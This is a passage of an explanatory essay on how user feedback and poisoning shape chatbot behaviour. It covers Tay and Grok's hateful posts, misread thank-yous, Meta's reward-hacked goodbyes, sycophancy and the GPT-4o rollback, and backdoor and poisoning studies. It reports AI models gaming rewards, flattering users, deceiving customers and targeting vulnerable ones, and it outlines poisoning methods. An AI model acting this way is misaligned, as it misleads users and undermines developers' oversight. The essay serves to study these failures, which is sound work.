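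| Imitation | Says things that become training text | The system's weights or stored phrases | Anyone |
| Reward | Reacts to what the system said | The system's weights | Anyone |

The last column assumes that the lessons are shared, not local.

When Tay repeated users' words on command, it did so in public tweets. Someone who saw a screenshot of a racist tweet without the command that produced it couldn't tell that Tay had only repeated a user's words, so the tweet looked like something Tay had learned.

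Exploring Possibility Space also quotes a developer whose chatbot probably did learn racism by imitation. A day or two after launch, the chatbot began insulting Asian people, and the developer traced this to one especially hateful user in the logs. The developer left the chatbot running, and several months later, after it had picked up more words from other people, it was much less racist but still had occasional lapses. This is one person's anecdote, but it fits how imitation works. A single talkative user can supply much of a new chatbot's language, and that user's share shrinks as other people talk to it.

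Goertzel's argument doesn't apply to a chatbot that learns only by imitation, because a prankster who keeps typing gibberish teaches it gibberish, even if nobody enjoys the result.

Echoing and mirroring can also combine with training on user feedback. A polite model may almost never produce an insult that users could reward. But a prankster can get it to produce one by asking it to repeat an insult or by starting a quarrel, and can then reward the result. The model might learn only to repeat insults on request or to return them in a quarrel, but that change would last, whereas echoing and mirroring alone cause no lasting change.

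### Insults in a car park

In *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, Tantucci and Culpeper (2026) studied mirroring with transcripts of five real arguments over parking spaces. They gave ChatGPT each argument one turn at a time, asked for the most plausible response by the next speaker, and compared its lines with what the people actually said.

The researchers scored each line for impoliteness. They gave two points for a stock insulting construction, one for each impolite word and one for "you", then adjusted for length. "You fucking idiot" therefore scores five before the adjustment. People's lines averaged about half a point more than ChatGPT's. Sarcasm and other indirect insults appeared in 27 percent of ChatGPT's lines and 9 percent of the human ones. For example, when one man threatened to smash another's glasses into his face, the real victim swore at him, while ChatGPT's version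 of the reply was "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?"

ChatGPT's lines became ruder as the arguments went on, by about 0.08 points per turn, though the estimate is imprecise (95 percent interval, 0.01 to 0.14). In one argument, ChatGPT wrote "I swear I'll key your fucking car". It was sometimes ruder than the real speaker. A woman who joined one argument had said "Excuse me" and asked someone to move, but ChatGPT had her say, "Jesus, get a grip".

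Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that a hostile conversation can override a chatbot's moral safeguards. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because they asked ChatGPT to predict what angry people would say. The real arguments tended to escalate, so a good prediction should too, just as a novelist writing the same scene would make the characters swear. A stronger test would be to insult the chatbot itself and see how it answers. They mention an earlier study by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT became less engaged than usual when prompts were rude, without clearly being rude in return.

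According to the abstract, AI can "learn" to be verbally violent, but nothing in the experiment changed ChatGPT's weights, so the arguments would not have affected what it said to anyone else. In *ChatGPT mirrors abusive language in heated conversations, study finds*, Desmarais (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the researchers used GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

### Grok in July 2025

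Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers questions in public on X, formerly Twitter. On 8 July 2025 it wrote fluent English while posting antisemitic remarks, recommending Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and calling itself "MechaHitler".

xAI blamed its own instructions to Grok. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. An update late on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to follow earlier posts in a thread even when they contained hate speech. The company therefore blamed the instructions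 and cleared the underlying language model, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports.

On this account, Grok was mirroring its users because xAI had instructed it to. The timing fits, since Grok began calling its earlier posts an unacceptable error at about 6 p.m. on the US east coast, roughly sixteen hours after the update, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025).

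But the old instructions may not be the whole cause. Czopek also reports that, a few days earlier, xAI had added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI says it identified the harmful old lines through experiments. If the new line was still in place during those experiments, the results would show that the old lines contributed to the posts, but not that the old lines alone would have caused them.

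Mirroring doesn't explain all of Grok's behaviour either. Engadget reports that some of the Nazi references were unprompted. Grok also attacked a "Cindy Steinberg", a name used by a troll account. CBS News found that when users pointed out the mistake, Grok admitted it several times but then went back to making antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation. A chatbot that simply followed its users would have accepted the correction. The historian Angus Johnston also rejected the idea that users had merely manipulated Grok, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

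Grok probably learned some of its offensive language by imitation. Alex Mahadevan, an AI specialist at the Poynter Institute, told Czopek that Grok had learned partly from posts on X, and that a single sentence in a chatbot's instructions can fundamentally change its answers. Grok may therefore have learned how extremists write long before July, and the new instructions may only have made it more likely to write that way. None of these reports gives evidence that users taught it to do so through votes or praise.

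In June, Musk had also asked users to post statements that were politically incorrect but true, for use in training Grok. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke isn't real and that Michelle Obama is a man. These are clear, grammatical sentences, so a model that learned from them would speak good English while spreading falsehoods.

Users' jokes can also reach a chatbot through web search, without any training. When someone asked Grok 4, a newer version, about itself, it could search for the answer and find posts about MechaHitler. Willison (2025) calls this the "Hitler surname problem" and reports that, to fix it, xAI instructed Grok 4 not to trust the web or X on questions about its own identity.

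## How well-meaning users teach the wrong lesson

Users can teach an AI the wrong lesson without meaning to. Some may rate a garbled answer well to be encouraging. Others enjoy being told they are right, and reward the AI for agreeing with them. Someone who speaks no French may ask for a sentence in French and praise whatever the AI produces. A developer who removed all the pranksters' feedback would still be training the AI on these mistakes.

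The mistakes have different causes. A polite user knows the reply was bad but doesn't say so. A user who likes being agreed with may sincerely think a bad reply was good. And a user who can't tell whether the work was done has no informed opinion to give, so reading their feedback more carefully won't reveal one.

### Thanks for trying

In 1994, Clifford Nass and his team reported that people were polite to computers. Students took a short lesson from a desktop computer and then rated it. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, while those who used an identical computer in the next room gave it 4.5. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people instead of 20, and the average was 5.7 on both computers. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a machine as a social being only while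 it is new to them. However, the computers in both studies were deliberately impersonal and never called themselves "I". People may be more polite to a chatbot that apologises and wishes them a nice day.

Politeness can mislead a training program even when it is sincere, because people thank each other for effort as well as for results. Nam and colleagues told their labellers to count "thanks!" as a sign that a programmer was satisfied. That may be accurate enough to estimate programmers' average satisfaction, but it is riskier if each thank-you becomes a training example.

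Kongsilp measured how much damage misread thank-yous can do. The experiments used simulated users and tested shopping and customer service, not language learning. Kongsilp ran 127 "lives", each starting with a fresh copy of a small language model and some lasting a simulated year. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. Each night the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted, mostly by learning to imitate them.

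In the shopping experiments, the model had to find and buy a product that matched a request. It started with an exam score of 13 out of 100, mainly because it usually ran out of time before buying anything. With a judge that knew the true result of each attempt, its score rose to about 62 within a week and stayed there. Models that judged their own attempts also improved at first, but then got worse. For five such models that could also read the users' comments, the average score peaked at 52 after about six days and had fallen to 5 by the end of the year.

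Kongsilp then built a separate model to score the users' reactions. It was given the request and what the user did and said next, but not what the shopping model had done. The first version did fairly well with users who reacted bluntly. For the next experiment, Kongsilp made the users more realistic by having some give up politely, and trained a second scoring model on a wider range of reactions. One shopper wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The shopping model bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left. The scoring model gave this reaction the highest possible score, so the failed attempt became a training example.

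On the first night, three of the five models that used this reader learned from one, two or three such failures. By the next day their scores had dropped to between 0 and 3, and they never recovered. A model that has stopped buying things produces only more failures, and users politely thank it for some of those too. The other two models reached 55 and 57.

A third, stricter reader scored a reaction only if it was a clear verdict on the result, so "thanks for trying", sarcasm and silence no longer counted. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0 percent of complaints and polite admissions of defeat for success, compared with 15.8 percent for the second reader. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances, 59 percent instead of 70 percent. After two weeks, four of the five models that used it scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 of models trained on true results. The fifth fell to 0 after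 learning from a single reaction on the first night in which the user had politely given up.

The scores of the four successful models then fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though no more than a tenth of their lessons were failures. Kongsilp does not settle on a cause. The strict reader had accepted only about two attempts a day, compared with about 20 for the judge that knew the true results. Having so few lessons may have caused the decline, but models in an earlier experiment had even fewer and mostly kept their gains for two weeks.

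Across 97 two-week shopping runs, models with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to end with lower scores. This is partly circular, since a model that has already collapsed has only failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, because all the models started at about the same level. Of the 20 models that used one of the three readers, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended with scores of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and it never accepted a lesson.

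The strict reader had an unfair advantage, because Kongsilp designed it after seeing the previous one fail and included in its instructions an example almost identical to the loafer shopper's farewell. The task was also unusually fragile, since the models learned to do nearly nothing except complete a purchase. One misread thank-you would hardly affect a large chatbot that trains on thousands of reactions at a time, but larger batches only help with errors that cancel out. If people regularly thank a chatbot for a certain kind of failure, training will reinforce that failure whatever the batch size.

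### Hearts for saying goodbye

Meta trained a chatbot on heart reactions, which people often give out of courtesy. Users of its Meta AI assistant can mark a reply with a heart, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would get a heart. They combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, then tested three versions of the chatbot with real users, each on at least a million prompts.

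| Weight given to hearts in training | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose 28 percent, from 10 to about 13 for every 10,000 replies. Safety scores fell in both versions trained on hearts.

The goodbyes were reward hacking, like Composer's broken tool calls. People often gave a heart as they finished a conversation, and replies containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The version trained hardest on hearts began to end conversations before the user had finished. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

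The people who sent those hearts were probably sincere, but a heart at the end of a chat may be for the whole conversation. Training credited it to the farewell, much as Cobot credited each reward to the last action it had chosen. Han and colleagues found that giving hearts less weight prevented the repeated goodbyes, though "bye" still became more common.

Their reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down justified refusals. They concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. The chatbots trained on hearts sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks.

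Training a model to be friendlier can make it less accurate and more likely to agree with users' mistakes. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a test in which a model answers the same questions before and after training for warmth, with and without a user's mistaken belief added. Han and colleagues did not report such a test on their chatbots.

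### The pleasure of being right

Sycophancy means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of truth or good judgement. Users are right to reward a chatbot for agreeing with a correct statement, but people also like agreement when they are wrong.

In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people read an AI's advice on hypothetical personal conflicts before responding to them. Sycophantic advice made them rate themselves about 2 points more in the right and 1.3 points less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated the sycophantic advice 0.6 points higher in quality than the other advice, and said they were more likely to seek the AI's advice again.

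Real votes show a weaker preference for agreeable replies. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. They had a language model score how far each reply agreed with the user. The winning reply was more agreeable in 28 percent of comparisons and less agreeable in 20 percent, and the rest were ties. This gap of about 9 percentage points grew to 14 when the user had made a correct factual claim, so some of the preference was justified. But it was largest, at 23 points, when the user had made an invalid claim about morality or a relationship.

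In another dataset, collected to study diverse values, annotators from five countries slightly preferred responses that did not agree with such claims. Whether people prefer agreement therefore seems to depend on who is voting and what they think the vote is for. Even when agreement is deserved, voting for it may teach a model that agreement in general earns rewards.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, found a related pattern in votes on Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average when the user seemed to have already adopted a false belief because of the chatbot. It was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their own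 values, probably because many of them came to regret it. The researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply, so the votes don't prove that users liked the risky part.

### How training amplifies agreement

Even if most users prefer to be corrected, training can make a model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training on a reward learned from people's judgements. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training the model endorses it with probability p. With an anchor of strength β, training changes this probability by

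p × (1 − p) × (A − C) / Z

A is the average of exp(reward / β) over the replies that agree with the user, C is the same average over the replies that correct the user, and Z is the average over all replies. Agreement becomes more common whenever A is larger than C.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with the false belief 20 percent of the time. Every correction gets a reward of 0.5. Nine in ten of the agreeing replies get 0.3, and the tenth, which is very flattering, gets 1. On average, agreement gets 0.37, less than correction. With a strong anchor, β = 1, training lowers the share of agreeing replies to 18 percent. With a weak anchor, β = 0.1, training raises it to 79 percent, and almost all of those replies are the flattering kind. When the anchor is weak, the exponential gives so much weight to high rewards that the few very flattering replies outweigh the many agreeing replies that users disliked.

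A model that almost always gives the correct answer before training is harder to corrupt. If the chatbot in this example had agreed with the user only 0.1 percent of the time before training, it would agree 1.5 percent of the time afterward, even with the weak anchor.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took a set of factual questions, added a user's wrong answer to each, and generated 64 replies that accepted the answer and 64 that corrected it. They then scored all the replies with the reward models. On 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The researchers also had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the questions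 where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest.

They also conjecture that the bias is worst when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply, because that person may share the mistake in the prompt. They have not tested this. If they are right, training on user feedback is especially prone to the bias, because the person who holds the false belief is nearly always the one who rates the reply. An annotator who reads the same conversation may recognize the mistake.

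Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief. The penalty should be just large enough to stop training from making agreement more common, or about 0.27 in the example with β = 0.1. To apply it, a developer must reliably detect both the false belief and the endorsement, but people often imply their beliefs without stating them. Shapira and colleagues derived the penalty mathematically but did not train a model with it.

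### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes from ChatGPT. It also changed the use of memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified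 the shift.

In an early assessment, OpenAI blames a combination of changes, not the votes alone. It did not publish a comparison of the update with and without the votes, so outsiders can't tell how much the votes contributed.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But OpenAI measures users' reactions in such trials partly by counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of votes. A model that had learned to win votes by flattery would likely do well. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users who tried it had reacted well. The company now calls this the wrong decision.

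OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, partly through user feedback, it could see that the model was misbehaving, so users' reactions may have helped to expose the problem as well as cause it. That night OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

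The company promised to test for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions and let volunteers try some updates early. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is hard because people's satisfaction after several months doesn't show which replies were responsible. Han and colleagues warn that long-term measures, such as whether people keep using a chatbot, can be much harder to predict from its replies than hearts are.

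### Was the model sycophantic already?

User votes may be blamed for sycophancy that a model already had. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. After pre-training and training to imitate example conversations, the models were already about as sycophantic on average as the finished versions. Training on preferences between replies increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

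Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help to explain why earlier studies disagreed about this. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions and found two tendencies that arise at different stages of training. Even models that had only been through pre-training were more likely to choose B when the question included a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B", and more so when the suggestion came from a professor. These models mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it afterwards, but every model with further training was more likely to change it.

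That further training included imitation as well as preferences, so Yao and colleagues' results don't show that people's approval taught the models to give in. The preferences in both studies also came from prepared datasets, unlike ChatGPT's votes. The findings still fit Shapira and colleagues' analysis, in which a reward makes existing agreement more common rather than creating it.

### Flattery for the few who want it

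In 2024, Williams and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a sensible majority would outvote the few who reward harmful flattery. They took a small chatbot that its developer had already trained to be safe, and used KTO to train it repeatedly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. In one setting, users confided in the chatbot as they might in a therapist, describing temptations such as drugs, theft or violence. When all the users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it within a few rounds of training.

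The researchers then changed the users so that only 2 percent rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage only those users and to give the other 98 percent suitable advice. Each conversation began with some background about the user, so the chatbot could earn approval from both groups by treating them differently. The majority's feedback didn't correct the replies given to the minority because the majority was rating different replies. In the main test, the background of the 2 percent suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot also learned to target them when other details set them apart.

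Behaviour this selective is hard to detect. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the chatbot that targeted 2 percent of its users scored about the same as the original. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to stop the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the data. But they improved the chatbot's test results, which could give a developer false confidence.

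The chatbot learned other ways to please users. When they asked about politics, it inferred their opinions from the question and strongly agreed with them, however extreme. When they were unsure about trying something harmful, such as smoking, it played down the risks, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that this last scenario is unrealistic.

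Language models generated all the votes in these experiments, and real people might not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal. Williams and colleagues reply that only a few would have to. The GPT-4o update shows that a chatbot trained partly on real users' votes can encourage impulsive behaviour, but OpenAI's account contains no evidence that the chatbot singled out particular users.

### Praise for work that wasn't done

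The customers in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment rewarded the chatbot for lying because they couldn't see that the booking had failed. They didn't want flattery and had no special weakness for the chatbot to exploit. The researchers tried to prevent this by having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had gone through, but learned to talk customers out of booking instead, which was harder to recognise as deception.

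Kongsilp's customer-service experiment shows that users can mislead a model even when the model doesn't try to deceive them. The model had to change flights, shop orders or phone plans in a database that the customers, played by another language model, could not see. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The model didn't complete the task, but the customer thanked it and said that was all they needed. The strict reader correctly recognised that the customer was satisfied, so the conversation became training data. Of all the conversations the reader accepted during training, 80 percent were failures for which the customers had thanked the model.

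Kongsilp tested two sizes of model for 30 days each. After training on customers' thanks, the larger model's pass rate on its exam tasks fell from 23 percent to 4 percent. Copies trained on true results also fell, to 13 percent, so misplaced thanks were only part of the cause. Most of those copies' lessons came from airline tasks, and they lost some of their ability at the others. The comparison is therefore clearer on airline tasks, where the copies trained on true results passed 35 percent at the end and those trained on thanks passed 2 percent. Each figure is an average of only three runs. The smaller model's airline score did not change with either kind of training, so a high share of bad lessons doesn't always ruin a model.

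A better reader would not have solved this problem, since the customers really were satisfied. The developer would have needed to check the database.

Users can often tell when language fails. A parrot's owner, for example, knows whether they understood the bird's request, and can tell from its reaction whether they brought what it wanted. But people also ask chatbots for language they can't judge. A user who can't read Japanese might ask for a business letter in Japanese, get one that is fluent but far too informal, and thank the chatbot for it. The recipient will notice the mistake, but the chatbot gets its feedback from the sender.

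## How much a few malicious users can change

Some users reward bad replies on purpose. Researchers call this poisoning, which means deliberately supplying training data or feedback that makes a model learn something bad. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why developers have seen little danger in it. First, one person's votes should be outweighed by everyone else's. Second, training on preferences should change a chatbot's tone and manners, but not what it knows. Third, users only rate replies, so they can't write the text that the chatbot learns from.

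The MIT researchers tested these assumptions by trying to teach a model that an imaginary African animal called a wag exists. They mainly used Zephyr-7B, a small public model, and trained it with KTO, the method that learns from single likes and dislikes. Of the 2,000 training examples, 200 were malicious and the rest came from an existing collection of ordinary preferences. In the main experiments, a simulated user got the model to produce a false claim and then voted for it.

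### Outvoting a malicious user

Honest users can outvote malicious ones only if they vote on the same thing. Suppose 200 people reward a chatbot for saying that the capital of France is Lyon, while 20,000 reward it for saying Paris. The malicious votes are about 1 percent of the total and will hardly matter. But if the same 200 people reward a claim about wags, they probably cast every vote on the subject. A million more votes on other subjects, such as pasta recipes or French geography, would shrink their share of the training data but wouldn't contradict them.

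Hillel and colleagues' results with false financial news fit this. Before training, the model chose a false headline over the correct answer 34 percent of the time. After training on 100 malicious examples mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, it did so 73 percent of the time. The number of malicious examples mattered more than their share of the data. The researchers suggest that the malicious examples all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary feedback is mostly about other things and doesn't counteract them.

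A few hundred malicious votes can also be a large share of the total, because honest users rarely vote. If they voted as rarely as the developers who used Google's coding assistant, it would take more than 33,000 replies to collect 200 honest votes.

Stronger evidence that the number of bad examples matters more than their percentage comes from research on pre-training text, not votes. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 bad documents to each model's training text. Each bad document contained a particular trigger phrase followed by random gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise, but 100 documents were not enough for any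 model. The largest models read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text.

More clean text probably didn't help because that text didn't contain the phrase, so the models couldn't learn from it what should follow. Someone who wanted a model to write gibberish after ordinary words would have to outweigh the effect of billions of ordinary sentences. The experiment therefore shows only that a few people can teach a model to write nonsense that most users would never see.

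Souly and colleagues found much the same when they further trained existing chatbots on example conversations. The number of bad examples largely determined the result, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. But in another experiment, a phrase made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this effect. The researchers did not test whether the gibberish would continue after the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

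For some kinds of poisoning, the percentage of bad examples may matter more than the number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack in which 2,000 bad examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000. The post concludes that the percentage determined the attack's success, but the result could also mean that 2,000 bad examples were already enough.

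### When clean data strengthens a bad lesson

Adding clean data can even make poisoning more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained two small models on 600 exchanges in which a user named Michael asked for the name of a bird and got one that had gone out of use since the 1830s. When Michael asked about other things, at most 10 percent of the models' answers sounded as if they came from the 19th century. The researchers repeated the training with 20,000 extra exchanges in which other users asked for a bird and got a name still in use. With the extra data, 72 percent of one model's answers to Michael and 77 percent of the other's sounded that way, while answers to other users rarely did.

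This is probably because the clean examples provided a contrast. In the first experiment, the old names could have been connected to either Michael or birds. The extra exchanges showed that questions about birds normally get modern answers, which left Michael as the explanation. Clean data on unrelated subjects did not have this effect.

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in several other settings, including an image classifier, but it isn't a general rule. In an earlier experiment they cite, a bad lesson almost disappeared when a quarter of the training data came from a clean source. Their own language models also learned by imitation rather than from votes. Still, a suspicious batch of feedback may seem harmless when developers test it by itself, then cause trouble once they mix it with the rest of the training data.

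### Can votes teach a false fact?

To find out whether preference training can change what a model knows, Hillel and colleagues first let the attacker put the false examples, including the replies, directly into the training data, which no ordinary user can do. The table compares the results with those of an attacker who could only write prompts and vote. In both cases, 10 percent of the 2,000 examples were malicious.

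| Attacker's access | False claim chosen from two options | False claim given in answer to an open question |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to the training data | 97% | 93% |
| Votes only | 51–65% | Little or no effect |

Before training, the model chose the false claim 5 percent of the time. The results with direct access show that preference training can teach a model factual claims as well as style. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem. The score also stayed at around 60 percent after the attack with votes alone.

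The results for votes alone are less alarming than they look. A model that guesses between two options will choose the false one half the time, so a rate of 51 percent may mean only that the model was no longer sure that wags don't exist. The higher rate of 65 percent is better evidence that it had learned the claim. But when asked what a wag was, the model answered much as it had before training, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were malicious. The false claim rose to 16 percent of answers when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, but a single attacker is unlikely to supply half of a real chatbot's feedback.

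Votes had even less effect with DPO, which learns from pairs of replies. The false claim appeared in 11 percent of multiple-choice answers and 5 percent of open-ended ones. The multiple-choice figure is much lower than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable.

A model can learn to prefer a reply without learning to give it often. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes two models trained with DPO on pairs of replies, a tenth of which favoured hostile opinions about AI. Both models learned to prefer the hostile reply in nearly all of those pairs, but on new prompts one expressed such opinions 30 percent of the time and the other only 7 percent. This may be because DPO compares two replies and doesn't require either to be common. Suppose a bad reply has a probability of one in a million and a good one has a probability of one in a thousand.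 If training cuts the good reply's probability to one in ten million and leaves the bad reply's unchanged, the bad reply becomes ten times as likely as the good one, but the model still almost never gives it.

Votes were much more effective at changing how the model wrote code. With 200 malicious examples out of 2,000, the model left out a security check in 60 percent of its answers to open-ended coding requests. Hillel and colleagues suggest that changing the code was easier because the model could already write insecure code but had to learn about wags from scratch.

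Insults are more like insecure code than like wags, because a chatbot already knows how to write them, so malicious voters would probably find it easier to make a chatbot rude than to teach it a false fact or a new meaning for a word. The researchers did not test insults, however, and a chatbot trained strongly against them might be harder to change than one with no firm habit of including security checks.

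### Rating replies without writing them

Users who can't write a chatbot's replies can still influence them through their prompts, as Tay's users did when they told it to repeat after them. But the large difference between direct access and votes alone shows that it matters who writes the replies. An attacker with access to the data can pair an ordinary question with a false answer, but a voter can only reward what the chatbot says in a conversation the voter has steered. The chatbot may then learn to say it only in conversations like that one.

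A separate reward model can add some protection. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, found that chatbots trained with one generally resisted malicious preferences until these reached about 5 percent of the data. This was partly because the attacker couldn't choose the replies used in the final stage of training.

### How a bad lesson spreads

What a model learns in one kind of conversation can affect others. ChatGPT, for example, began to mention goblins too often. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company had accidentally given high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures while training its models to adopt a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's replies and two thirds of its mentions of goblins. But during training, mentions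 of goblins and gremlins increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

OpenAI also found many mentions of goblins in the example replies it used to train a later model, GPT-5.5. It thinks a rewarded habit can spread when a company reuses a model's replies as training text, because the next round of training teaches the model to imitate them. OpenAI's own training system, not users' votes, rewarded the goblin habit, but a habit rewarded by malicious users could spread in the same way.

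More serious habits can also spread from one task to others. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answers containing code with security flaws that the answers didn't mention. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to 20 percent of a set of unrelated questions, saying for instance that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. The same code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for example for a lesson. Betley and colleagues therefore think the model learned from the apparent intention behind the code as well as from the code itself.

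One explanation is that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of people in pre-training, and later training makes it act as a helpful assistant. As *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) puts it, secretly insecure code fits a malicious character better than a competent assistant, so training on it moves the model towards such characters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in models trained by reinforcement learning, so reward can cause it as well as imitation.

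If this explanation is right, the effect of teaching a chatbot to swear depends on what sort of person swears. The forum post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* describes an experiment that trained a small model on about 2,000 factual answers, which another model had rewritten with swear words while keeping the facts the same. The small model became rude and less coherent on unrelated questions, but it was mostly harmless. Of the 75 answers that an automatic grader rated worst, the experimenter judged only 10 to be clearly malicious. The grader tended to mark answers down for swearing even when instructed not to.

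*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* describes a similar informal test, which trained a small model on 200 correct answers about excrement. The model occasionally gave dangerous advice on other subjects, such as mixing household cleaning products, and did so more often than a model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions. All the training examples in both tests were crude, whereas a chatbot whose users mostly reward politeness would get much more mixed feedback.

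How far a habit spreads seems to depend partly on the instructions a model is following when it learns the habit. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 versions of two small models to pick up habits such as mentioning goblins or praising the user. Each version learned its habit under one set of instructions, such as to act as a helpful assistant or play an unusual character. Habits tended to spread further when the instructions left the model close to its default personality. Most people talk to a chatbot in its default personality, so habits learned from their feedback may be especially likely to spread.

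In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) report that the more strongly a model learns a behaviour in one area, the more that behaviour appears in others. The relationship was similar across model families and sizes. So a few malicious votes that barely change a chatbot's replies on one subject are unlikely to greatly change its replies on all the others.

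### From experiments to real chatbots

Unlike commercial training, Hillel and colleagues' experiments used small models, simulated malicious users, and ordinary feedback from a prepared dataset. Companies may filter votes or limit how much each account's votes count, and they often combine votes with other rewards, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. The researchers could not test these private safeguards, but they contacted major chatbot developers about the problem.

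Larger models would not necessarily be safer. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, poisoning the 13-billion-weight models took no more bad documents than poisoning the smallest ones. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues concluded in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* that larger models are more susceptible to poisoned training data.

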